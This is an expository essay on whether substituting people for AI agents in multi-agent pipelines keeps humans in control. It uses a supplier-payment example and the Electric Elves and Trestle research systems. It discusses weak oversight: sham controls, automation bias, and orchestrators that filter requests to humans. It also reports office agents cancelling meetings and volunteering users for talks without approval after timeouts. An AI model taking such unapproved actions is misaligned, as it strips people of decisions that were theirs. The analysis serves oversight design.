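# Putting People into the Roles of AI Agents: When It Preserves Control and When It Does Not

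## Interchangeable roles and the claim that they keep people in control

A multi-agent pipeline is a workflow in which several AI agents with separate roles pass work to one another. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through its own sequence of actions, such as searching files, writing code or sending messages. Most agents today run on large language models. Each role is a job defined by its inputs, permitted actions and outputs, whether an AI agent or a person fills it.

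A common safety argument is that people stay in control of a pipeline, however many agents it contains, if a person can fill any of its roles. The premise is that a role is only a job description, so a person can fill it as well as a program can. Designers of office agents and robot crews worked with versions of this idea in the early 2000s, and some recent software represents people and agents in the same way.

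Substitution means putting a person into a role that an agent holds or would hold, for all or part of a pipeline run. Control means the ability to notice a problem, understand it, and change the outcome before it becomes irreversible. The claim is that substitution secures control. Regulators have a stake in whether this is true. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. A company that has to show oversight can easily point to a person in a role.

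### What each role sees and may do

Suppose a company lets four agents pay its suppliers.

| Role | Sees | May do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | All open invoices and the budget | Write and revise a list of payments (supplier and amount) |
| Worker | One line of the list and the supplier's record | Prepare a transfer, and send it to the bank once it has passed review |
| Reviewer | The prepared transfer and the original invoice | Pass the transfer or send it back |
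| Monitor agent | A log of suppliers, invoice numbers and amounts | Pause the pipeline and cancel transfers that have not yet left |

The bank holds each transfer in a queue for ten minutes. After that the money is gone.

Suppose a fraudster has sent the company false bank details for a real supplier, and they have ended up in the supplier's record. A person in the planner's role cannot catch this, because the payment list contains no account numbers. A person watching the log sees an ordinary amount going to a familiar name. Only the reviewer's role would let the same person compare the account number on the invoice with the one on the transfer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person may set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the result, and that each position comes with different information,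 delay and workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action.

### The case for interchangeable roles

In its strongest form, the claim is that people can take over any part of the work, because every part belongs to some role and a person can fill any role. On this view, each role has fixed inputs and outputs, so the rest of the pipeline can keep running whether a person or an agent fills it. A company can therefore put people where the stakes are high, take them out where agents have proved reliable, and put them back when an agent fails.

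The closest thing to a theory behind this is the "open agency" model, which Eric Drexler proposed while he was a researcher at the University of Oxford. Drexler contrasts it with the older picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent whose goals and plans are hidden inside it. In an open agency, generative models produce several competing plans on request, other models criticise and compare them, and people choose which to adopt. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitoring guides revisions. Drexler writes that the architecture "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles".

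Drexler wrote that sentence to make a different point, that one very capable AI model could fill any or all of the roles, so dividing the labour does not require dividing the competence. The interchangeability claim instead takes it to mean that people could fill the roles, which is a natural reading because people have always held such roles in large projects. But in Drexler's proposal, people still choose among plans, and AI systems support that choice with evaluation and explanation. His version of control therefore depends on people keeping that role, much more than on their being able to fill all the others.

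Another advantage of this arrangement is that people can usually read what the components hand to each other, because a plan must make sense to the component that receives it. Drexler himself attaches caveats to this claim. Handoffs also give people points at which to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes agents that produce streams of tiny, low-stakes actions with no clear decision point, whose combined effects may be severe. A pipeline divides such a stream at each handoff, although each worker still produces its own stream between handoffs.

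Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, a position paper, make the case for putting human-agent systems before full autonomy. People in these systems supply missing information, give feedback on outputs and assume control when the stakes are high. The paper adds an argument from accountability: with a person in a supervisory role, the law has somebody to hold responsible. It also gives gradual automation a simple formula. The utility of an agent system is

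U = V · S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of human work and C_e the cost of errors. The right amount of human involvement is whatever makes U largest, and Zou and colleagues expect that amount to shrink as AI improves. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so by the paper's own reasoning the best human share is already smaller than when it appeared.

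*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three working systems (Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI) in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. It also notes that users of OpenAI's browser agent Operator could take control of the browser and do a step by hand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to divide classification between a machine and a person. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a preset probability. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, the joint decision is more accurate when the person may choose only from that set.

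These results measure how well the task gets done. They don't measure whether a person could stop something harmful in time, and the case for interchangeable roles is weaker there. Zou and colleagues accept that human involvement can become a bottleneck in some time-critical applications, but argue that for complex work a slight delay is worth it if success becomes much more likely, and that designers can bring people in only at critical decision points. That is a fair reply, but it treats delay as just one more drawback to weigh. A person who cancels a supplier payment in the eleventh minute has added to C_h without reducing C_e. Drexler himself regards single agents as efficient and unproblematic for driving and board games, which have fast decision cycles. His model fits work such as building a factory or developing a drug.

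### The substitution myth

A much older objection, from people who study how operators work with machines, starts with a list. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that set out, in eleven statements, what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the statements. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever side performs it better.

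The literal reading assumes that a function can be moved from one agent to another without changing anything else. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, called this assumption the "substitution myth" in 1997. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reprint their comparison of automation's promises with experience. Automation was supposed to free people's attention and require less knowledge of them. In practice, it gives them more to track, requires new knowledge, and may leave them without the context they need for a decision. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, also observe that automation gives operators more monitoring work.

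Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, retell a case in which a new computer system for monitoring heart-surgery patients did not show rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable way. So before each operation the staff plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and called up that window, which they came to call the "normal" screen. The staff had acquired a new job that nobody had designed when the machine took over a function. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that substitution works when parts neither interact nor wear out, but that the members of a working system interact almost by definition.

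Most of this research was about machines replacing people, but the objection also applies when people replace machines, as in the interchangeability claim. Bradshaw and colleagues make it about reducing automation as well as expanding it. When a person takes over the reviewer's role at the company above, reviews slow from sixty transfers an hour to twenty, because the person needs three minutes for each. Finished transfers pile up waiting for review, and the planner works from a budget that no longer matches what the company has paid. If the monitor agent raises an alarm whenever a review takes longer than a minute, it now raises one every time.

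The person may also do something the agent never did, such as phone the supplier. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that an automaton accepts only the inputs its rules define. It ignores anything else, falls back to a default, or misreads it. A person who can only press "pass" or "send back" has to behave like an automaton too, and loses the flexibility that was the reason for bringing in a person. Language models have weakened this part of the objection, because the reviewer can now write an explanation that the next agent can read, though the agent may still misread it.

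In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how people and automation can get along together. (MABA-MABA, "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) De Winter and Dodou find this advice less useful because it gives an engineer no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function. They also defend Fitts. The 1951 report urged "great caution" about assuming that people can watch complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down. It added that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for at least a short time beforehand. Fitts was more critical of the list than his defenders are, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

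The objection refutes the idea that a swap leaves the pipeline unchanged, but it doesn't show that the swap gives people less control. A human reviewer who slows payments by reading each one may well give the company more control than it had before. This depends on what the person can do in the altered job.

### Five conditions of control

Sterz and colleagues propose that oversight is effective only if the person has the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the right intentions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar requirements for reviewers: evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in, and a way to change the result. Under these requirements, a well-meaning person inside a pipeline needs time, information, skill, authority, and independence from the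 agents under review, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another.

The time condition is a sum:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can undo it. Suppose the worker pays the same invoice twice, and the duplicate appears in the log as it enters the bank's ten-minute queue. A person who checks the log every five minutes may take five minutes to notice it. Finding out whether the second payment is an error or an instalment takes four more, deciding what to do takes one, and cancelling takes one. The total is eleven minutes, which is one minute too late to stop the payment. If the person checked every three minutes, the total would be at most nine, which is soon enough to cancel it.

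At machine speed, agents act faster than even a diligent person can read, judge and respond. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not help either when an agent's actions are irreversible. Designers can, however, build in time for review. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when agents run freely and when they stop for a person. It allows that review after the fact can also be meaningful oversight, but such review preserves control in the sense used here only if somebody can still reverse the result.

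To be informed about a run, a person needs situation awareness as well as access to the log. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who joins in the middle of a run has to build it from scratch while the budget runs down.

Skill is hard to maintain because automation tends to erode it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The Fitts report had already raised the concern that pilots who rely on the autopilot get worse at manual flying. This loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task is called the out-of-the-loop problem. It is a problem for any plan that keeps people in reserve in case the agents fail.

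The person's authority has to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody acts on the person's objections. If an agent asks for consent after it has taken an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification. This also bears on the accountability argument, because Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they have the causal power, the knowledge and the self-control. A company that names a responsible person without providing these has someone to blame but has not gained any control.

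A loss of independence is the hardest failure to notice. If the human reviewer reads only the worker's own summary of the invoice, the review can be no better than the summary. People may also depend on the system to be asked at all. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an uncertain agent sends its request for human input to an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, and the orchestrator decides whether a person sees the request. Even when people have separate evidence, they may not use it. Experimenters have spent decades studying automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to do nothing when it raises no alert, despite other available evidence.

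### Four positions for a person

A human-agent team is a group in which people and software agents hold interdependent roles. Whatever the official name of a person's role in such a team, the person usually stands in one of four relations to the agents:

- A monitor watches automation and must notice unprompted when to step in.
- A fallback operator may attend to other things but must take over when asked.
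- An adviser answers an agent's questions while the agent keeps carrying out the task.
- An approver gives or withholds the consent that the system needs before a given action.

A transfer of control occurs when an agent passes a decision or task to a person, or a person passes one to an agent. A transfer to a person while the task is running is called a takeover.

The four terms of the time sum apply differently to each role. The monitor needs time for all four. The fallback operator gets help with noticing, since the system raises the alarm, but then has to understand a situation that someone else was handling until a moment ago. An adviser can be slow if the agent can wait safely for the answer, but sees only what the agent's question brings up. The time limit does not run while the approver decides, because the payment does not enter the bank's queue until the approver agrees. However,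 transfers pile up while they wait for approval. At three minutes each, sixty transfers an hour would keep three approvers busy without a break, and a company that employs only one will be tempted to ask for faster answers. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that the quality of review can drop when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

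## Electric Elves: office agents that waited for a person's decision

An approver may also fail to answer. A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000, when its members built software assistants for themselves and let them manage the group's meetings. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about 15 agents, nine of which each represented one person. The group called these personal agents "Friday", after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

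Each Friday agent tracked its user through the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver on a handheld computer. If the user seemed too far away to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel the meeting, postpone it or let it go ahead without the user. It then passed the answer to the other participants' Fridays, which told their users. The agents also ordered lunch by fax and posted everyone's location on a web page. Once a week they held an auction to choose the next speaker at the research meeting, and a Friday could bid for its user by stating whether the user was able and willing to present.

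This is close to the arrangement the interchangeability claim describes. Friday's role was to make sure its user arrived when the others expected, and either Friday or the user could make the decisions this required.

### Early mistakes

Friday at first learned from its user when to ask. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-week trial of a prototype with five people. Whenever Friday suggested a change to a meeting, it also asked whether the user would let it make such decisions alone. A learning program turned the answers into two decision trees (sets of if-then rules), one to predict what the user would choose and the other to predict whether Friday should ask. Of two of the more experienced users, one gave Friday full autonomy after it had stopped making errors within ten meetings, while the other, whose Friday kept guessing wrong, gave it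 no autonomy.

Withholding autonomy looks like the cautious choice. In the running system, however, it meant that Friday waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit: after five minutes without an answer, Friday acted on its own. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article that first appeared in 2002, list some of the failures that followed:

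- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
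- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. It had asked him first, but the time limit expired and it fell back on a bad rule.

Better rules would have prevented some of this, though Scerri and colleagues think the program would have needed a very large amount of training data to learn them. The time limit had also changed the user from an approver into an adviser whose silence counted as permission. Pynadath had the right to decide whether the research meeting took place, but he lost the decision by not answering within five minutes.

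### Why a single handover fails

While one Friday waits for its user to decide, the others still have the meeting scheduled for three o'clock, so their users leave their offices and go to the room. Every minute without an answer then wastes everyone's time, and the absent user may not even know there is a question to answer.

Earlier designs for handing decisions to people mostly did not allow for a late or missing answer. Scerri and colleagues give the example of LookOut, a calendar assistant that weighed the benefit of acting against the benefit of asking. Ignoring delays is reasonable for one person at one workstation. But if an agent working with a team can only keep a decision or hand it over for good, both choices are risky. The team may wait for an answer that never comes, or get a prompt decision from an agent that knows less than the person.

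A fixed time limit only partly solves the problem because people's response times vary so much. The researchers' users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation, but about an hour on a handheld. If the chance of an answer on each device is the same in every minute, 37% of questions sent to a workstation and 92% of those sent to a handheld would go unanswered within a five-minute limit.

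Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions that either pass the decision to someone (possibly back to the agent) or change the team's plans to allow more time. They write H for a human decision, A for the agent's, and D for a change of plan, such as a postponement. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides. In HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if the user still hasn't answered when the extra time runs out. The sequence stops as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

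Chalupsky and colleagues give an example from the working system. Five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks its missing user what to do. At the starting time it is still waiting, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. A mistaken postponement does less harm than a mistaken cancellation, and the other participants at least know what is going on.

### The expected-utility model

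To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average value to the team over everything that might happen. The calculation needs these quantities:

- EQ_e(t) is the expected quality of the decision if e, a person or an agent, makes it at time t. It takes account of both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
- P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t. Its integral over an interval is the chance that the answer comes in that interval.
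- W(t) is the total cost to the team of having no decision until time t. It rises, or at least does not fall, until a deadline after which no more costs accrue.
- D_value is the amount of time that a change of plan buys, and D_cost is what the change itself costs the team.

If c is whoever holds the decision at time t, a decision at that moment is worth EQ_c(t) − W(t). The expected utility EU weights this by the chance of an answer at each moment:

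EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [EQ_c(t) − W(t)] dt

Suppose the agent asks e and takes the decision back at time T if it has heard nothing. The formula then splits into two parts:

EU = ∫₀^T P(t) · [EQ_e(t) − W(t)] dt + [EQ_A(T) − W(T)] · ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

The first part covers answers that arrive before T. The second part multiplies the value of the agent's own decision at T by the chance that no answer has come by then.

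A change of plan at time Δ moves the team back to a cheaper point on the cost curve. For a decision at some later time t, the total cost is

W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

The team has already lost W(Δ). It then loses more at the lower rate as it keeps waiting, plus a penalty for the change. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it should start, the next minute without a reply adds only as much loss as a minute of waiting did 15 minutes earlier.

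No strategy is best in every situation. The agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting outweighs the benefit of the person's judgement. If the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the person is always equally likely to answer, that point may never come, and it can be right to hand over the decision permanently. Postponing helps most with people who are moderately likely to respond, because extra time makes little difference when someone is about to answer anyway or cannot be reached.

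Friday planned its actions with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The designer specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm then computes the best action in each state by considering which later states each action is likely to lead to. For a meeting, the state included who held the decision, whether they had answered, the time, and the user's location. Friday could ask for a decision, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether its user would attend.

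The rewards and penalties followed the model, with some additions. Interrupting a user by phone carried a larger penalty than sending a message to the workstation, and Friday was penalized if the team expected its user at a different time from the one Friday predicted. The designers also gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled out another run of fifty. The algorithm had computed an action for each of a meeting's roughly 2,800 states, so Friday could change its action as soon as its user moved or the meeting came closer.

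### A simplified example of how long to wait

The following example is much simpler than Friday's actual calculation. An agent asks a person for a decision and must choose when to stop waiting and decide for itself. The person answers at a constant rate p per minute. A human decision is worth h and the agent's is worth a. Waiting until time t reduces that value by W(t), and the slope of W(t), written w(t), is the reduction per further minute.

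Over a very short time dt, the chance of an answer is p · dt, and an answer improves the outcome by h − a. Waiting costs w(t) · dt. If w(t) rises steadily from zero, waiting therefore pays until

w(t) = p(h − a)

If p = 0.1, an answer takes ten minutes on average. With h − a = 10 and w(t) = 0.2t, the right-hand side is 1, and the agent should wait 5 minutes. The person has about a 39% chance of answering by then. On average, asking leaves the team 2.1 units better off than if the agent decided immediately, compared with 10 units if the person answered instantly.

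Now suppose the losses from waiting grow a thousand times faster, so that w(t) = 200t. The agent should then wait 0.005 minutes, or 0.3 seconds, and the chance that the person answers by then is about 0.05%. The person's speed and judgment are unchanged, and the agent still offers them the decision, but the offer is now worth only 0.0025 units. Even a trivial loss from interrupting the person would make it better not to ask.

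Postponing the meeting can help at the slower pace. Suppose the agent has waited five minutes and can postpone the meeting, which resets the harm from waiting to zero. The person is as likely to answer in the next five minutes as in the first five, so the postponement is worth another 2.1 units, and the agent should make it if it harms the team by less than that. At the faster pace, the same postponement is worth 0.0025 units. To give the person a real chance to answer at that pace, the designers would need a way to keep the harm from waiting near zero for several minutes, as a bank does when it keeps a transfer in a queue.

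### Seven months of use

Up to ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. In seven auctions to choose a speaker, the agents picked the winner five times. People stepped in twice, in unusual circumstances such as a guest's first visit.

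Scerri and colleagues report that none of the listed blunders recurred after the Markov decision process replaced the learned rules. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The designers also wrote the new costs with the four known failures in mind, so not repeating them was a fairly easy test.

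The model's estimates depended heavily on where the user was. The user is an active participant in the small meetings below and a passive participant in the large ones.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
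| Large, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, and they shouldn't be taken literally. The last row matters more because it shows that asking first is no better than not asking when a large meeting is about to start and the user is elsewhere.

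Experiments with Friday's settings support this. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked its user in more states at first, then in fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday's own decisions were good enough. When it was very high, Friday decided alone despite its poor judgement, because a slow reply would have done too much harm. A person therefore has little say when delay does the most damage, which is correct by the standard of team utility but bad for anyone relying on that person for control.

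The need for longer strategies extended beyond this office. Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy passed the decision on more than once. The speaker auctions, however, were so regular that three lines of code could replace the full planner with little effect on timing. The code waited for the team leader and then let the agent choose, and it closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the planner.

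Users could also set rules in advance. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting. The planner then avoided any action that might lead to a forbidden situation. Rules like the lunchtime one need no response from the user at the time, so they would work however fast the agent acted, but they cover only situations the user thought of beforehand.

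People also adapted to the agents. Some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a public page. The project had set out to study coordination among software agents. In a retrospective also called *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list privacy, social norms and the question of when agents should act alone among the issues they had not anticipated.

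### When the estimates are wrong

The model needs figures for how quickly people answer and how good their decisions are. Friday treated any answer from its user as correct. In the simplified example, if the person has left their desk and now takes an hour to answer on average instead of ten minutes, the agent should wait only 50 seconds. If it still waits five minutes, the team ends up 1.6 units worse off than if the agent had never asked.

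A wrong estimate of judgement can take the decision away from the person, even though they keep the formal right to decide and the log will record that the agent asked every time. If the designer sets the human advantage h − a at 1 when it is really 10, the agent waits 30 seconds instead of five minutes, and the person's chance of answering in time drops from 39% to about 5%. The formula does not correct this error. An agent that has over-generalised, as Tambe's Friday did, is likely to look more reliable than it is.

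If the person's judgement is no better than the agent's, then h − a is zero or negative and the agent should not ask. Perhaps more often, the person's judgement is better only after they have had time to think. The general model allows for this, since EQ_e(t) can change over time, but the calculations for Electric Elves held it constant for each decision. In the fast version of the example, an answer within 0.3 seconds would be a reflex and unlikely to be worth h. Where an action can be undone, Scerri and colleagues suggest letting the agent act first and the user reverse the action later, but they left that for future work.

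They also treated each decision separately. They acknowledge that an agent is less likely to get a prompt answer when the same user has many other decisions to make. Suppose five agents question the person in the example, and each agent's answer rate drops from 0.1 to 0.02 per minute. Each agent should then wait only one minute, and its chance of an answer in that time is about 2%. Agents may also compete for the attention of an operator who can take over a task from any robot in a crew, or of a remote adviser to a fleet of robotaxis.

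## Trestle: an operator who could take over any robot in an assembly crew

A user who answered a Friday agent only had to make a decision, but an operator who takes over from a robot also has to do its work, often starting partway through. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied this kind of takeover in the mid-2000s in a NASA-funded project called Trestle. They hoped a few operators on Earth would one day oversee many robot teams building large structures in orbit, such as solar power arrays a kilometre wide.

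Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, describe a crew that built a square frame on a laboratory floor from four beams and four connectors, called nodes. The nodes stood on casters, as a rough imitation of conditions in space, so a careless push could send one rolling away. Each of the three robots had its own role:

- The Roving Eye carried a pair of cameras and found the parts by reading bar codes on them. The other robots had no cameras of their own.
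- The Crane lowered a hollow square over a node to hold it still.
- The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, held each beam with an electromagnet and pushed its ends into the nodes.

No robot could install a beam alone. The Mobile Manipulator could not insert a beam until the Crane had braced the node, and it needed the Roving Eye to send it positions continuously while it steered the beam in. The Roving Eye had to stay at a corner until the beam was in place. The crew repeated the sequence at the other end of the beam, and then on the other three sides.

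A remote operator could take over a task from any of the robots. The researchers called this "sliding autonomy", because control could move back and forth during a run. They also split most tasks into acting and monitoring the action, and a person could take either part. When the Roving Eye lost sight of a bar code, the operator could steer the camera, since people search a room more cleverly than a program that scans it in a grid. The program still decided when the search was over, because the operator couldn't tell whether the program had recognised the code. In docking, the reverse was often better. The robot was good at pushing the beam in, but the remaining gap was about as small as the error in its measurements, so a person watching the video could better judge whether the beam was fully in.

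### Four ways to share the work

The researchers compared four modes. Under full autonomy, the robots worked and recovered from errors without a person. Under full remote control, the operator drove all three robots. The other two modes mixed autonomy and remote control. With help on request, the robots could call the operator, but the operator could not interrupt them. With help from either side, the robots could call the operator, who also watched throughout and could take over at any time. The operator was a fallback operator in the first mixed mode, and both a monitor and a fallback operator in the second.

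Operators sat with their backs to the robots. They saw video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the parts' positions, and steered with a puck-shaped knob. When operators were to help only on request, the researchers switched off the screen and gave them something else to do until a sound signaled a request.

Outsiders were supposed to be the operators, but after 14 hours of training they were still three times slower than experts, so two members of the project took their place. In random order, each built 12 sides of the frame by full remote control, 16 by helping the robots on request, and 20 by helping either on request or on their own initiative. The robots built another 24 sides alone, for a total of 120 trials. The times below leave out failed runs.

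| Mode | Trials | Success rate | Average time per side | Operator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 24 | 75% | About 438 s | None |
| Help on request | 32 | Better than autonomy for one operator, no better for the other | Within 437–492 s | Low for one operator, high for the other |
| Help from either side | 40 | Generally between help on request and full remote control | Within 437–492 s | About half that of full remote control |
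| Full remote control | 24 | 96% | 729–911 s | Highest |

Heger and Singh (2006) report in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* that the mixed crews worked almost as fast as the robots alone, with reliability close to that of full remote control. But the samples were small. Full autonomy succeeded on 18 of 24 sides and full remote control on 23 of 24, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two were equally reliable. Both operators also knew the system as its builders did.

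One operator took slightly longer on average when free to step in than when waiting for a call, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues suspect that this operator was overeager and took over tasks the robots would have finished sooner. The other operator found it frustrating to help only on request. The robots call a skilled person often because their records show that the person is good at the work, so a strong operator may barely return to the other task before the next call. Simmons, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, later reported much lower workloads for operators who only answered requests, but the second operator did not fit that pattern.

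### A Markov model of the crew

Heger and Singh also modelled how the robots' and the operator's abilities together determine the team's performance. They used Markov models, which, like Friday's planner, represent states and the chances of moving between them.

A chain with four states is enough to show why help on request did so little for one operator. The robots start in the state "working". With probability a they finish the side alone. Otherwise something goes wrong, and with probability d they recognise it and move to the state "operator called". If they don't recognise it, the side fails. Once called, the operator rescues the side with probability r. The chain ends in either "finished" or "failed", and the chance of finishing is

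P(finished) = a + (1 − a) · d · r

The trials give a = 0.75. If the operator rescues 96% of sides, the success rate of full remote control, then r = 0.96. This is probably optimistic, because the operator takes over a job that has already gone wrong.

| Share of problems the robots recognise (d) | Chance of finishing one side | Chance of finishing all four sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 57% |
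| 1 | 99% | 96% |

The last column assumes that success on one side does not affect the next. In the middle row, replacing this operator with one who never fails would raise the chance of finishing a side only from 87% to 87.5%. Teaching the robots to recognise all their problems would raise it to 99%. Sellner and colleagues also attribute the disappointing result to undetected problems, since help on request can only improve on autonomy if the robots detect the failures they need help with. If the robots miss most of these failures, the researchers recommend letting the operator watch and step in, which gives the team a second chance to notice them.

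### How the robots decided to ask

The robots did not call for help after a fixed number of failures. The system kept records of how often each party succeeded at a task and how long successful and failed attempts took, with separate records for each operator. It also took account of earlier failures, since a robot that had just failed was more likely to fail again. From these records it calculated the expected time to finish if the robot made the next attempt:

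E(robot) = P(success) · T(success) + P(failure) · [T(failure) + E(rest)]

T is the average time of an attempt with that outcome, and E(rest) is the expected time of the best option after a failure. The system made the same calculation for the operator and gave the attempt to whichever had the lower expected time. For operators who were still learning, it extended their learning curve to predict the next attempt.

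Suppose the Mobile Manipulator has failed once to dock a beam. A second attempt would succeed 30% of the time, taking 60 seconds if it works and 100 if it doesn't, or 88 seconds on average. An expert operator always succeeds in 120 seconds. If the robot tries again and calls the expert only after another failure, the expected time is 88 + 0.7 × 120 = 172 seconds. Calling the expert immediately takes 120 seconds, so the robot does that. If the operator is a novice who takes three times as long, calling immediately takes 360 seconds and trying again first takes 88 + 0.7 × 360 = 340 seconds, so the robot tries again.

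If an attempt takes m seconds on average and succeeds with probability p, calling the operator immediately is faster than making one more attempt only if the operator needs less than m/p seconds. In this example, the limit is 293 seconds.

Friday weighed the quality of a decision against the harm from delay, but these robots compared only times. Sellner and colleagues considered adding the costs of labour and repairs but left that for later. Their method also made it hard for an operator to refuse a task. If the operator tried to hand back a task that the system had calculated a person would do better, the system would probably reach the same conclusion and return it at once. The system also did not track the operator's workload, so several robots could request help at the same time and have to wait. Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, and the system mainly requested a task back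 by counting an attempt as a failure once it had run well beyond its usual length.

### Operators called in cold

An operator who has been doing something else must first find out what has gone wrong. To solve this, the researchers had the system record the last few seconds and replay them when a robot asked for help. To find out what the recording should contain, they tested 32 people on failed attempts to dock a beam. Each person saw an example of each of seven kinds of error, then had to identify the error in each of a series of new recordings. Between recordings they played a video game, so that they would be thinking about something else when the next one began.

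The researchers varied the length of the recording (a still picture, or 5, 10 or 20 seconds) and the display. Everyone saw the Roving Eye's video. Some also saw the computer drawing of the beam and node, some saw video from two more cameras, and some saw all of these. Each person worked through six recordings in each of four combinations.

People answered fastest with the Roving Eye's video, the drawing, and a recording of 5 to 10 seconds. Response times included the replay, and nobody could answer until it ended, yet people still took longer with a still picture. This suggests that a few seconds of history save more time than they take to watch. Additional camera views slowed people down, perhaps because they had to combine several pictures in their heads, whereas the drawing already combined that information.

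People identified errors most accurately after watching 20 seconds of recording, and more accurately with the extra cameras than with the Roving Eye's video alone. Sellner and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose between speed and accuracy, though they note that a wrong diagnosis can waste more time than a quick answer saves. The test was easier than many real emergencies, since people chose from seven errors they had already seen and did not have to repair anything. Some emergencies also leave no time to watch a recording, such as when a driver must take back control of a moving car.

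### Keeping the other robots in step

The other robots checked for themselves whether the operator had finished a task, so they did not rely on the operator to tell them when to continue. For example, when the operator used the Crane to brace a node, the Roving Eye kept watching the Crane. Once the Roving Eye saw that the node was secure, the Crane stayed in place, the Mobile Manipulator approached with the beam, and the Roving Eye turned to follow the beam's tip. The operator could brace the node in any way, because the robots checked only whether the task was complete.

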